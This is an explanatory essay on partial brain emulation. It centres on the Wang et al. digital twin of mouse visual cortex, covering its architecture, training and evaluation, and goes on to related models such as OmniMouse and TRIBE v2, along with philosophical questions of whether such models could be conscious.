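# Digital twins and foundation models of single brain regions as partial brain emulation

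## What a region-level brain model is and why one might stop at a region

A region-level brain model is a computer model of one brain region or circuit, without the rest of the brain. Neuroscientists use such models to predict or explain how a region's nerve cells respond, most often in the part of the mouse brain that handles vision. A related but older and more ambitious idea is whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of an entire brain closely enough to behave as it does. Researchers want whole brain emulation for science and medicine, and some also want it for making artificial intelligence safer. But it carries a moral risk, because software that faithfully reproduces a brain might have experiences, including bad ones. Modelling only one region might keep some of the benefits and avoid that risk.

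Neurons are brain cells that receive electrical and chemical input from other cells and, when the input is strong enough, send a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. In mammals, much of the brain's outer surface is cortex, a thin layered sheet of neurons with different patches for sight, touch, movement and other functions. The parts beneath the cortex are loosely called subcortical structures. They include the thalamus, which sits near the centre of the brain, passes most sensory signals to the cortex and receives many connections back, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or in a piece of one, and the synapses between them.

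Even without ethical reasons, the size of mammalian brains is a reason to model only a region. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers can record the activity of more neurons than that, about a million at once in a mouse, but this is still only around 1% of the brain. The survey predicts that recording a whole mammalian brain at single-neuron resolution will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

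### From prediction to emulation

Brain models differ in how much of the brain's own mechanism they contain. The field's usual distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation, on their account, reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind those results, at some chosen level of detail. A footnote puts this formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next under the influence of inputs I and gives rise to outputs O:

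x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, update rule F and output rule G, simulates the first if, given the same inputs and starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Even a very accurate copy of a chaotic system drifts away from the original, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard for brains, which requires only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise.

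How much detail the copy needs is a separate question. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from modules of classic AI down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, participants favoured the middle of this range, somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

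Models that only predict responses are at one end of the range. A digital twin is one such model. Researchers fit it to recordings from particular animals or people so that it predicts their neural responses to new input. The best-known example, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang et al., 2025), covers the mouse visual cortex. Its last part, the readout, turns features shared across all the animals into predicted activity for each recorded neuron. The part before the readout is an artificial neural network whose units and connections don't represent particular cells or synapses.

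In the footnote's terms, a twin's outputs are quantities from inside the brain, part of x itself, so they match the brain in much finer detail than the diary model's do. But the rule F that produces them comes from a fitting procedure and need not equal f, so a fitted predictor is an emulation only in a weak sense. A researcher can use the twin to estimate what a given neuron would do if the mouse saw a new film, but not what would happen if one synapse weakened, because the twin doesn't represent individual synapses. Wang and colleagues did find that their model, which learned from activity alone, could predict cell types and some of the wiring. A good functional fit therefore contains some information about the mechanism, although the model doesn't use that wiring to compute its outputs.

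Biophysical simulations, which compute the electrical activity of simulated neurons and synapses, are further along the range. The Allen Institute, an American research institute, and Japanese partners ran one of the mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It had nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The headline overstates the result somewhat. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation, calls it a technical milestone, and his survey with Zanichelli and Schons still places mouse modelling at the proof-of-concept stage. Such models include a lot of biological mechanism, but their builders use algorithms to infer much of the connectivity, and the simulated activity doesn't necessarily match the neural activity of any real mouse.

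Emulation proper is at the far end. The survey's later web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), requires a model at minimum to cover approximately all neurons, respect an accurate synapse-level connectome, include diverse cell types, use at least simple spiking neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. (The earlier edition's threshold for a whole brain is 90% of the neurons, while the later edition's is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.) A region-level model cannot meet the first condition because it covers only one region. It could in principle meet the others within that region, and would then be a partial emulation in a strong sense. A digital twin that learns only from activity is not based on a connectome and has no spiking neurons. Its data are usually slow as well, because calcium imaging, the optical method behind most very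 large recordings, often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second.

This range is not a ranking. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on whole brain emulation, complained in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that the Oxford work dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and neglected system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does from its inputs and outputs. Fitting a digital twin is system identification. The survey, too, lists inferring function from structure alone as an unsolved problem, so a perfect scan would not make functional models redundant.

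### The argument for stopping at a region

The moral case for stopping at a region can be set out in four steps:

1. Emulating brains has value for science and for AI safety.
2. Much of that value lies in models of single circuits.
3. A single circuit is not a subject of experience.
4. So modelling circuits alone keeps much of the value and avoids the moral risk of creating a being that experiences something.

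Step 1 combines a scientific argument with a safety argument, and the scientific one is firmer. Andreas Tolias, the twin's senior author, explains in Bai (2025), *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, that scientists can run far more experiments on a good model than on animals and then repeat only the most promising ones in a real brain. The safety argument rests on the hope that AI systems built on the brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the survey, began with that motive but writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he is now less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing.

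Sandberg and Bostrom give some support to step 2, since they call partial brain emulations important milestones and "useful in themselves". However, the survey leaves open whether one can isolate a region such as the cortex or the cerebellum at all and still model it faithfully. A modeller tests the scientific part of step 2 by comparing the model's predictions with fresh recordings and asking which animal experiments the model could replace. To judge the safety parts of steps 1 and 2, one asks which alignment proposals need a whole mind and which could use a circuit.

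The argument depends most on step 3, and several modelling decisions affect whether that step holds. The modeller has to choose which brain parts to include and whether to leave out the circuits for pain and emotion. The choice of parts depends on theories of where consciousness arises. The modeller must also decide whether the model's output may alter its next input, for example through a simulated body, and must check the finished system for the properties that theories of consciousness treat as evidence. Step 4 is also weak, because premises about single circuits support a conclusion only about circuits that stay single, and the conclusion may not hold once somebody joins two models that are each harmless alone.

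### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

A subject of experience is a being with phenomenal consciousness. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. The neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from this definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and adds that the experience need not involve emotion; seeing a grey patch would be enough. He also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system does. Predicting neural activity accurately is something a twin does, so it does not by itself show that the twin experiences anything.

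Sentience is a narrower notion, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Philosophers call this felt goodness or badness valence. Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some scientists use it to mean only responsiveness, in which case a thermostat might count as sentient.

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that one can wrong it and not merely damage it. Ethicists disagree about what confers this status. Seth cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between narrow sentientism, on which only beings with valenced experience count, and broad sentientism, on which any conscious being does. Suppose, contrary to step 3, that a model of visual cortex had bare visual experience but no pleasure or pain. One could wrong it on the broad view but not on the narrow one, so if the broad view is right, removing the pain circuits would not solve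 the moral problem.

The argument also assumes that a system without experience raises no such moral issue, but Seth mentions a suggestion by Long and colleagues that it might also be wrong to frustrate an unconscious AI system's preferences. This worry seems slight for a response predictor, which has nothing much like a preference.

### Whether software could be conscious at all

All of this assumes that software could be conscious. Computational functionalism holds that it could, because computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness, whatever hardware carries them out. It grew out of functionalism, the broader view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and what it does, not on what it is made of.

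The best-known argument that silicon can support consciousness is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts. Each part has exactly the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces, so the person's behaviour never changes. Replacing one neuron would surely not end the person's experience. If replacing all of them would, then experience must fade or vanish somewhere along the way while the person carries on talking as before. That seems absurd, so proponents conclude that the person would still be conscious with a fully silicon brain.

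Seth collects several objections to the argument. Ned Block points out that it begs the question, because anyone who thinks the material matters will expect experience to change as the material does. Others doubt that exact replacement parts could exist. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unfeasible number of places. Seth acknowledges that these objections don't refute functionalism, but they do show that a silicon brain is not easy to imagine correctly.

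*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the classic argument that running a program is not enough for a mind. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a program's rules for handling Chinese symbols and give fluent answers without understanding any of the symbols. Searle concludes that an artificial mind would need causal powers equal to those of the brain. The argument is mainly about understanding, and about consciousness only by extension. Searle applies it to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena, which would include a brain emulation.

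In Seth's version, which he calls biological naturalism, only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Living cells continually rebuild themselves and regulate their own chemistry, and he argues that perception and feeling grow out of these processes of staying alive. A computer running a model of a neuron does none of this. Seth says that simulating a thing generally does not produce it, and gives the example of a simulated rainstorm, which gets nothing wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth grants this for anything that is itself a computation, so the two examples leave open whether consciousness is one. Kleiner also argues, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth appeals to may not be unique to living things.

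If Searle or Seth is right, no software model on an ordinary computer raises the worry about experience, whether it emulates a whole brain or a patch of visual cortex. The moral reason for stopping at a region then disappears, though the shortage of data remains. But Seth writes that his case may be wrong altogether, and he told Nautilus that if simulating a conscious system does produce one, he is being less cautious than he thinks. A modeller who gives computational functionalism even a modest chance of being right still has to find out whether step 3 is true.

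Functionalists disagree about which computation matters, and the disagreement is important here because a twin is a weak emulation. Some hold that the precise internal computation matters. On that view, predicting the cortex does not by itself give a twin any of the cortex's relevant properties, and one has to examine the network the twin runs. Others hold that only the overall input-output behaviour matters, so a twin becomes more like the cortex in the relevant respect whenever its predictions improve.

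## Building a digital twin of mouse visual cortex

How much a digital twin resembles the cortex, beyond producing similar outputs, depends on its network and on how training set the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). The twin in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* is a good one to examine because Wang and colleagues published their methods and code in detail. They recorded from the visual cortex of mice watching films, trained one large network on data from eight of the mice, and reused most of that network for other mice.

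In *Author Correction*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026) corrected several details of the network's design in the original methods and added an important feature that the first version had left out. They state that the changes do not affect the results or conclusions.

### Recording the mice

The team used 14 mice, genetically modified so that their excitatory neurons (which tend to make other neurons fire) contained a protein that glows when the cell is active. The researchers opened a 4 mm window in the skull over the right visual cortex and gave each mouse at least five days to recover. They then fixed its head above a treadmill, with a monitor 15 cm from its left eye, and scanned the tissue through the window with a laser microscope. Using this method, called two-photon calcium imaging, they recorded from about 135,000 neurons across all the mice. Some of the neurons were in the primary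 visual cortex (V1), where most visual signals first reach the cortex, and others were in neighbouring areas that process the signals further.

The microscope measured each neuron six or seven times a second. Software turned the neuron's brightness into an estimate of its spiking, and the team filled in values between the measurements to match the film's 30 frames a second. The twin's training data therefore contained only one real measurement for every four or five frames, so the twin cannot have learned when individual spikes occur.

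Neurons in visual cortex also respond differently depending on whether the mouse is running, how alert it is and where it is looking. A camera filmed the left eye at about 20 frames a second, and software extracted the position and width of the pupil, which widens when the mouse is more alert. A sensor on the treadmill measured running speed. Without these measurements, the model could not distinguish changes in neural responses caused by behaviour from noise.

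The recordings left out inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, because these neurons did not carry the glowing protein. The scans also covered only layers 2 to 5 of the cortex's six layers. The twin therefore models only excitatory neurons in part of the visual cortex, in mice that could run but could not turn their heads.

### The four modules

The network has four modules. The perspective and modulation modules prepare the input, and the large core turns it into features for the readout.

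A mouse can move its eyes even when its head is fixed, so the same film frame may fall on different parts of the retina at different times. The perspective module takes in the frame and the position of the pupil, and works out what image reaches the retina. A small network first converts the pupil's position into three angles of eye rotation. The module then follows a straight line from each point of a model retina, in a direction l that takes the rotation into account, until the line meets the monitor at the point

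m = [(m0 · mz) / (l · mz)] l

where m0 is the monitor's position relative to the eye and mz is the direction perpendicular to the screen. The brightness of the film at m becomes the brightness at that point of the retina. Most of this module is ordinary geometry, and what leaves it is the same film seen from the mouse's point of view.

The modulation module is a small LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. It takes in running speed and pupil size and produces a short list of numbers that represents how active and alert the mouse is. The model copies this list to every position in the visual field and passes it to the second half of the core.

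The first half of the core is a convolutional encoder. A convolution slides a small filter across an image and applies the same weights everywhere, so a filter that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the image. The filters here also extend over time, which lets them respond to motion. The encoder has three blocks of two layers each, and after each block it merges neighbouring positions to shrink the output. The team shifted the filters in time so that predictions could use only frames the mouse had already seen.

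The second half of the core is recurrent, meaning that its earlier activity affects its later activity. It consists of several memory units called Conv-LSTMs, which are LSTMs that work on maps of the visual field instead of single lists of numbers. At time t, each unit combines the encoder's features, the behaviour signal and the previous outputs of the memory units. From these it computes a proposed update G and three "gates", I, F and O, with values between 0 and 1. It then updates its memory C and its output H:

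C(t) = F(t) ⊙ C(t−1) + I(t) ⊙ G(t)

H(t) = O(t) ⊙ tanh(C(t))

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying two maps element by element. The unit keeps its old memory when F is close to 1 and discards it when F is close to 0. The map I controls how much of the update enters the memory, and O controls how much of the memory the unit outputs. A twin's response to a frame can therefore depend on what came before it, as a real neuron's does.

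Wang and colleagues also built a version, CvT-LSTM, that uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models. Before computing the gates, it compares every position in the visual field with every other position and mixes information between them according to how well they match. This lets it link distant parts of the picture in a single step, whereas a convolution combines only nearby positions. The two versions had very similar accuracy with the full training data, but the plain Conv-LSTM did better with only four minutes of film. The team suggests that convolution may suit the problem, or that the attention version may have needed more tuning.

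The outputs of all the memory units together form a map H(t) with 512 features at each position. For every recorded neuron, the readout has a position p in this map, a list w of 512 weights and a single number b. It takes the features at p, written h(t), and computes the predicted response r(t):

r(t) = exp(h(t) · w + b)

The position specifies which part of the visual field the neuron responds to, and the weights determine which features it responds to there. The exponential keeps the prediction positive, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. The core's memory feeds back into the core, which matters for theories of consciousness that use recurrence as a criterion, but the predicted responses do not feed back into anything.

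The feature that the original methods left out is that the team ran four versions of most of this network side by side. According to Wang and colleagues, the model has four "heads", each with its own weights for the modulation, core and readout modules, while all four share the perspective module and the grid of readout positions. The model standardises the logarithms of the four predicted responses and averages them to get the final prediction. The other main changes concern the details of the two versions of the core:

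| Detail | Methods as first published | Conv-LSTM, corrected | CvT-LSTM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units in the network for pupil position | 8 | no change | 16 |
| Behavioural inputs | running speed, pupil size, change in pupil size | no change | running speed, pupil size |
| Size of the modulation module's memory | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Nonlinear function in the encoder | GELU | ELU | GELU |

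The correction adds that some Conv-LSTM versions also received a map of each feature's location in the visual field, and it fixes typographical errors in the equations. The corrections don't change what kind of model the twin is, but anyone rebuilding it from the 2025 text would have built a different network. The code published with *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* contains the attention version. It runs best on a modern graphics card but can run without one, so using a finished twin takes far less computing power than the biophysical simulation on Fugaku.

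### Training

Training adjusts the weights of all four modules together so that the predictions come closer to the recordings. If y is the recorded response of neuron i at time t and r is the predicted one, the quantity to minimise is

L = Σ (r − y log r)

where the sum runs over all neurons and times. For one neuron at one moment, the slope of the loss is 1 − y/r, which is zero only when r equals y. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts in which larger counts also vary more. Because of this, the loss is more forgiving of an error when the response is strong: predicting 5 instead of 3 costs more than predicting 32 instead of 30.

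Each training step used five stretches of film, each a little over two seconds long, and the full schedule had 102,400 steps. The team chose settings such as the learning rate and network size on a separate group of mice, which kept them from tuning the design to the animals on which they later reported results.

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the model to see how much each one contributed. Accuracy fell by 2.3% without the perspective module, by 2.8% without the modulation module, and by less than 1% when purely spatial filters replaced the encoder's space-and-time filters. The choice of loss function had a larger effect, with Poisson loss outperforming squared error by 9.6%. But they attribute most of the model's accuracy to the amount of training data rather than to these design choices.

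### Normalised correlation

A neuron does not respond in exactly the same way each time the same film plays, so even a perfect model could not match every recording. Researchers deal with this by showing the test film several times and averaging the responses. They then compute the correlation between the average recorded response ȳ and the average predicted response r̄, and divide it by an estimate of the highest correlation that the noise allows. With N showings, normalised correlation is

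CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_abs = Cov(r̄, ȳ) / √[Var(r̄) Var(ȳ)]

CC_max = √{ [N Var(ȳ) − V] / [(N − 1) Var(ȳ)] }

Var and Cov are the variance and covariance over time, and V is the variance of the response in a single showing, averaged over the showings. If the neuron responded identically every time, V would equal Var(ȳ) and CC_max would be 1. When responses are noisier, averaging cancels more of the variation, so Var(ȳ) falls further below V and CC_max decreases.

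Suppose a researcher shows a film twice and records one neuron at the same four moments each time. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First showing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Second showing | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average response | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Twin's average prediction | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The responses to each showing have a variance of 5, and the average response has a variance of 4, so CC_max = √[(2 × 4 − 5) / (1 × 4)], or about 0.87. The prediction has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 2 with the average response, so CC_abs = 2 / √(2 × 4), or about 0.71. Dividing 0.71 by 0.87 gives a normalised correlation of about 0.82. This is higher than the raw correlation because part of the mismatch comes from noise that no model could predict.

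Correlation ignores scale, so a twin that predicted twice these values would also score 0.82, even though its firing rates were wrong. Averaging over showings also hides how much the neuron's response varies from one showing to the next. The score has to be squared to give a share of variance, so a normalised correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the explainable variance. Wang and colleagues report the median over neurons, so half of a mouse's neurons score below the published figure.

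By this measure, the design was 25–46% more accurate than the previous best model of this kind, by Sinz and colleagues in 2018, when both were trained and tested on the same recordings from three mice. It also predicted activity in the higher visual areas about as well as in V1, even though neurons in those areas respond to more complex features.

### Fitting a new mouse

A recording session can last only until the mouse stops paying attention or the equipment drifts, so one animal can't provide enough data to train a large network well. Wang and colleagues therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of neural responses to films from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They trained one core, which they call the foundation core, on all of these data.

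They then froze the core's weights, attached new perspective, modulation and readout modules, and fitted only these modules to the new mouse's recordings. For each neuron, this means finding where in the visual field it responds and how to combine features that the core already computes.

To measure the benefit, the team fitted models with the foundation core to four new mice, using between 4 and 76 minutes of film. For comparison, they trained individual models with the same four modules, differing only in that the core learned from that one mouse. The individual models needed more than 60 minutes of data to pass a median normalised correlation of 0.65 in every mouse, while the models with the foundation core needed less than 30. This reduction in data applies only to each additional mouse, because the 900 minutes used to train the foundation core had to be collected first.

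Visual features learned from eight mice were enough to describe thousands of neurons in another mouse, so the visual cortices of different mice must respond to films in quite similar ways. Their circuits may still be wired differently, since different circuits can produce similar responses.

### Stimuli outside the training set

Predicting responses to another natural film is a fairly easy test, because the new film resembles the old ones. Earlier models often failed on artificial patterns. The team therefore tested its twins on still photographs and four kinds of artificial stimulus: drifting striped patches, flashing dots, visual noise moving in one direction, and clouds of dots that moved together, spread, shrank or rotated. Neither the core nor the new modules had been trained on any of these.

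The foundation core improved accuracy on all of them. On the striped patches, twins with the foundation core passed a median of 0.55 after fitting on 16 minutes of natural film, while individual models needed more than an hour. In the University of Göttingen's *AI looks deeper into visual system* (2025), co-author Fabian Sinz emphasises this ability to predict responses to kinds of stimulus the twins weren't trained on.

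A stricter test is whether the twin gets the properties of individual neurons right. Many neurons in visual cortex prefer edges or stripes at a particular angle. The team showed moving noise at 16 angles to three mice and to their twins, about 30,000 neurons in all, and measured each neuron's preference with an orientation selectivity index:

OSI = |Σ r̄(θ) exp(2iθ)| / Σ r̄(θ)

Here r̄(θ) is the neuron's mean response to noise moving at angle θ. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all angles and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one orientation. Among neurons whose index in the twin was above 0.5, the twin's estimate of the preferred orientation differed from the real one by a median of 4°. Among neurons with an index above 0.3, the median difference was 7°. Random guesses would give a median difference of 45°.

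These results are very good, but they cover only some of the neurons. 11% passed the higher threshold and 43% the lower one. Leaving out the rest is reasonable, because an orientation preference means little in a neuron that barely has one. A researcher can also apply the threshold using the twin alone. For neurons with strong spatial preferences, the twin also located the part of the screen each neuron responded to, with an error of about 2° of visual angle or less, but most neurons did not respond selectively enough to the flashing dots for this test.

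The new stimuli were all pictures on the same kind of monitor, shown to head-fixed mice with no task. The tests don't show how well the model would predict neural activity in a mouse that was free to explore or needed to use what it saw. Wang and colleagues wrote in the 2024 preprint of *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* that researchers would need new animal experiments to confirm that the core works for other animals and other kinds of stimulus.

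### The MICrONS mouse

One mouse has both a digital twin and a detailed map of its wiring. The mouse comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), the project that densely mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Researchers recorded neurons in the living mouse and then reconstructed the same tissue using electron microscopy. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) point out that in 1979 Francis Crick gave almost exactly this as an example of an impossible request.

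The researchers imaged the living mouse in 14 sessions over about a week and recorded an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in V1 and three neighbouring areas. Each session had about 84 minutes of stimuli, mostly ten-second film clips. They then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and photographed them with five electron microscopes over about six months. Software traced the cells through the images and detected more than 500 million synapses.

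Bae and colleagues checked the software against synapses that people had marked by hand. About 96% of the synapses it reported were real, and it found 89% of the real ones. Tracing the long, thin fibres that carry signals away from neurons is harder. In the 2025 release, people had corrected the tracing of these fibres for only 1,433 neurons, and to different extents. The researchers also had to match cells in the electron microscope images to neurons in the recordings. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, and automatic methods matched more with somewhat lower accuracy. MICrONS therefore has a lot of wiring and activity data, but not a complete wiring diagram for all the recorded neurons.

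A twin is especially useful for this mouse because the electron microscopy required killing it, so researchers can't record its responses to new films. Fitting the twin was harder than usual because each session provided only 33 to 53 minutes of usable training film. Individual models reached median normalised correlations of 0.48–0.65 across the sessions, which rose to 0.58–0.76 with the foundation core. Researchers can now run the twin on stimuli that the mouse never saw and compare the predicted responses with the shape and wiring of the same neurons.

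The comparison relies on the 512 readout weights for each neuron, which Wang and colleagues call a functional barcode. Some neurons were recorded in more than one session, and barcodes from the same neuron in different sessions were more alike than barcodes from neighbouring neurons. The barcode therefore captures something about a neuron that is stable across sessions.

The team then trained simple classifiers to predict anatomy from the barcodes. Weighting each class equally, the classifiers identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%) and which of 11 cell types it was with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). The cell types sit at different depths, and images from deeper tissue are noisier, so the cell-type classifier might have detected depth instead of cell type. To check this, the team compared a classifier given only depth with one given both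 depth and the barcode, and found that the barcode added information. But this check doesn't show how much of the 32% accuracy is due to depth.

The paper's abstract says that the model "accurately predicted anatomical cell types", which seems generous because the classifier is wrong two times out of three. The result is still surprising for a model that learned from activity alone. The readout positions also reproduced the known map of the visual field across the cortex, including its reversal at the border of V1. Other studies used the barcodes to predict the shape of some neurons' dendrites, the branches on which they receive input. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) used them to study which neurons connect to which.

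### Network weights and synapses

The digital twin of the MICrONS mouse and the map of its synapses describe the same piece of brain, but the twin's weights do not correspond to individual synapses. A convolution uses the same weights at every position in the visual field, while the cortex has separate synapses for each position. The frozen core keeps the same weights for every new mouse, though no two mice have the same synapses. The core must also account for all processing from the retina to the recorded neurons, including in the thalamus, without separate parts for each stage.

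Good prediction also doesn't require one particular set of weights. The Conv-LSTM and attention versions work differently but predict about equally well with enough data. Even within one twin, the four heads have separate weights for the same task. If the recordings don't determine which of several networks is correct, fitting a network to them can't reveal the mouse's wiring.

A researcher therefore can't use the twin to study the effect of silencing one neuron or weakening one synapse. Silencing a neuron in a real cortex affects the neurons it connects to, but each recorded neuron in the twin is only an output at the end of the network, so deleting one doesn't change the others. Deleting a unit in the core would change many predictions, but it wouldn't be equivalent to silencing any particular cell.

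## Choosing among the other kinds of brain model

The mouse twin predicts responses to films well, but it doesn't use what the neurons were doing a second earlier, it covers only part of one sensory system in one species, and it has no individual cells to silence. These limits may matter to a builder, and other kinds of brain model avoid some of them. Those models differ in what their output signals represent, what they carry over from one moment to the next, how much data they need and how much of the brain they cover.

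### Forecasting activity and decoding behaviour

Some of the variation that the twin must treat as noise reflects ongoing activity in the rest of the brain. A model can predict part of this variation if it also receives the activity of the same neurons a moment earlier, or of other neurons at the same time.

Early models of this kind used neural activity without the visual stimulus. The Neural Data Transformer (2021) uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict neural activity from other neural activity. Its first layer combines the signals from all the neurons, which suits a fixed set of neurons. POYO (2023) estimates what the animal is doing from neural activity. It handles each neuron's signal separately, which makes it easier to pool recordings of different neurons. A later version, POYO+, covers about 100,000 neurons.

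*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with the twin's. The team includes Andreas Tolias and Fabian Sinz, who also worked on the twin. OmniMouse is a neural foundation model, a large network that researchers pretrain on neural activity from many subjects and can then adapt to new subjects or tasks. Its training data contain more than 150 billion measurements of single neurons, from 323 recording sessions with 73 mice. The data cover 3.1 million excitatory neurons in visual cortex, compared with about 66,000 for the twin's foundation core.

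The network cuts each neuron's activity into short pieces and adds a label to every piece, so that it can tell which neuron the piece came from:

ID = W₁E(neuron) + W₂E(session) + W₃E(animal)

Each E is a list of 128 numbers learned in training, and the W matrices convert these lists to the network's internal format. Each neuron has its own list, so the whole dataset requires about 400 million numbers, and every additional neuron adds another list. Willeke and colleagues name this as a limitation because it means that training on larger datasets takes a lot of compute.

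During training, the network receives part of a recording and has to reconstruct another part. The target is usually the last second of activity in 3,072 randomly chosen neurons. There are 119 "masking configurations", which specify what the network may use to predict it. One configuration provides only the preceding activity, another only the film, and others combine the film with the simultaneous activity of some neurons that are not targets. In some configurations the network must also reconstruct the mouse's running speed, pupil size and gaze from its neural activity. The quantity to minimise is

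L = L(neurons) + 0.1 × L(behaviour)

where the first term is the same Poisson loss that the twin uses and the second is squared error. Because of this training, one network can forecast activity, predict responses to films and decode behaviour.

The version with 80 million adjustable weights made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.25 with the recordings when it was given only the previous second of neural activity. Adding the film raised this to 0.34. With the film and the activity of 256 other neurons, the correlation was 0.37. These figures are not comparable with the twin's median of 0.65, because they are for single showings and are not corrected for noise. Willeke and colleagues also trained a small OmniMouse and competing models on the same eight sessions, and the small OmniMouse did better on everything except decoding running speed.

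Willeke and colleagues also tested whether a bigger network or more data would help more. Increasing the number of sessions from 8 to 323 raised the 5-million-weight version's score for forecasts with film from 0.25 to 0.32. Going from 5 to 80 million weights on the full data added another 0.02, and going to 300 million added nothing. They conclude that a shortage of data limits current models, even for the mouse's relatively simple visual system. A builder would therefore do better to record more mice and show them more varied films before paying for a larger network. But the returns are modest, since about 40 times as many sessions added only 0.07. The team hopes that richer data could bring sudden new abilities, as happened with language models, but the improvement so far has been gradual.

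OmniMouse uses past activity but has less lasting memory than the twin. It processes activity in two-second windows and carries nothing over from one window to the next, whereas the twin's memory units pass their contents forward at every step. A user could feed OmniMouse's forecasts back in as past activity for the next second, and the simulated activity would continue without any recording. In the published forecasting tests, however, the past activity always came from real mice.

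### A compact predictor

Researchers working on macaque monkeys found that a network can make good predictions with far fewer weights than the tens of millions that the scaling results might suggest it needs. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), Benjamin Cowley, Matthew Smith and Jonathan Pillow showed macaques carefully chosen photographs and recorded which neurons in visual cortex responded to each. They trained large networks on these data until the networks outperformed competing models by more than 30%, then compressed the result to about a thousandth of its size, small enough to send as an email attachment.

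The compact model is also easier to analyse. Its model neurons all first extract similar simple features, such as edges and colours, but differ in how they combine them. Some of the model neurons for V4, an intermediate area of visual cortex, respond to dots, which Cowley suggests may help with recognising eyes.

Cowley's result shows that a network can predict the responses of cortical neurons well while being far simpler than the tissue that contains them. This doesn't contradict the OmniMouse results, because Cowley's task pairs one picture with one response, while OmniMouse also has to represent movement, past activity and behaviour for 73 animals.

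### Predicting human brain scans

Two-photon imaging is too invasive for healthy people, so models of the human brain usually rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow rises a few seconds after neurons become active, and each measurement averages over a very large number of neurons.

TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026, predicts the fMRI signals of a person watching a film, listening to a podcast or hearing speech. It predicts the signal at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex and in 8,802 small blocks of tissue in eight subcortical regions (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). Human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each surface point represents very roughly 800,000 of them.

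Most of the processing happens in existing AI models, whose weights the team left unchanged. A video model, an audio model and a language model turn the stimulus into lists of features, two per second. A transformer then combines the features over a window of 100 seconds and produces a summary z(t) for each second. The last layer converts this into the predicted scan of person s:

y(t) = W(s) z(t)

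W(s) is a table of weights for that person, so it has the same role as the twin's readout. The team also trained a table for an "unseen subject", which predicts how a typical person would respond.

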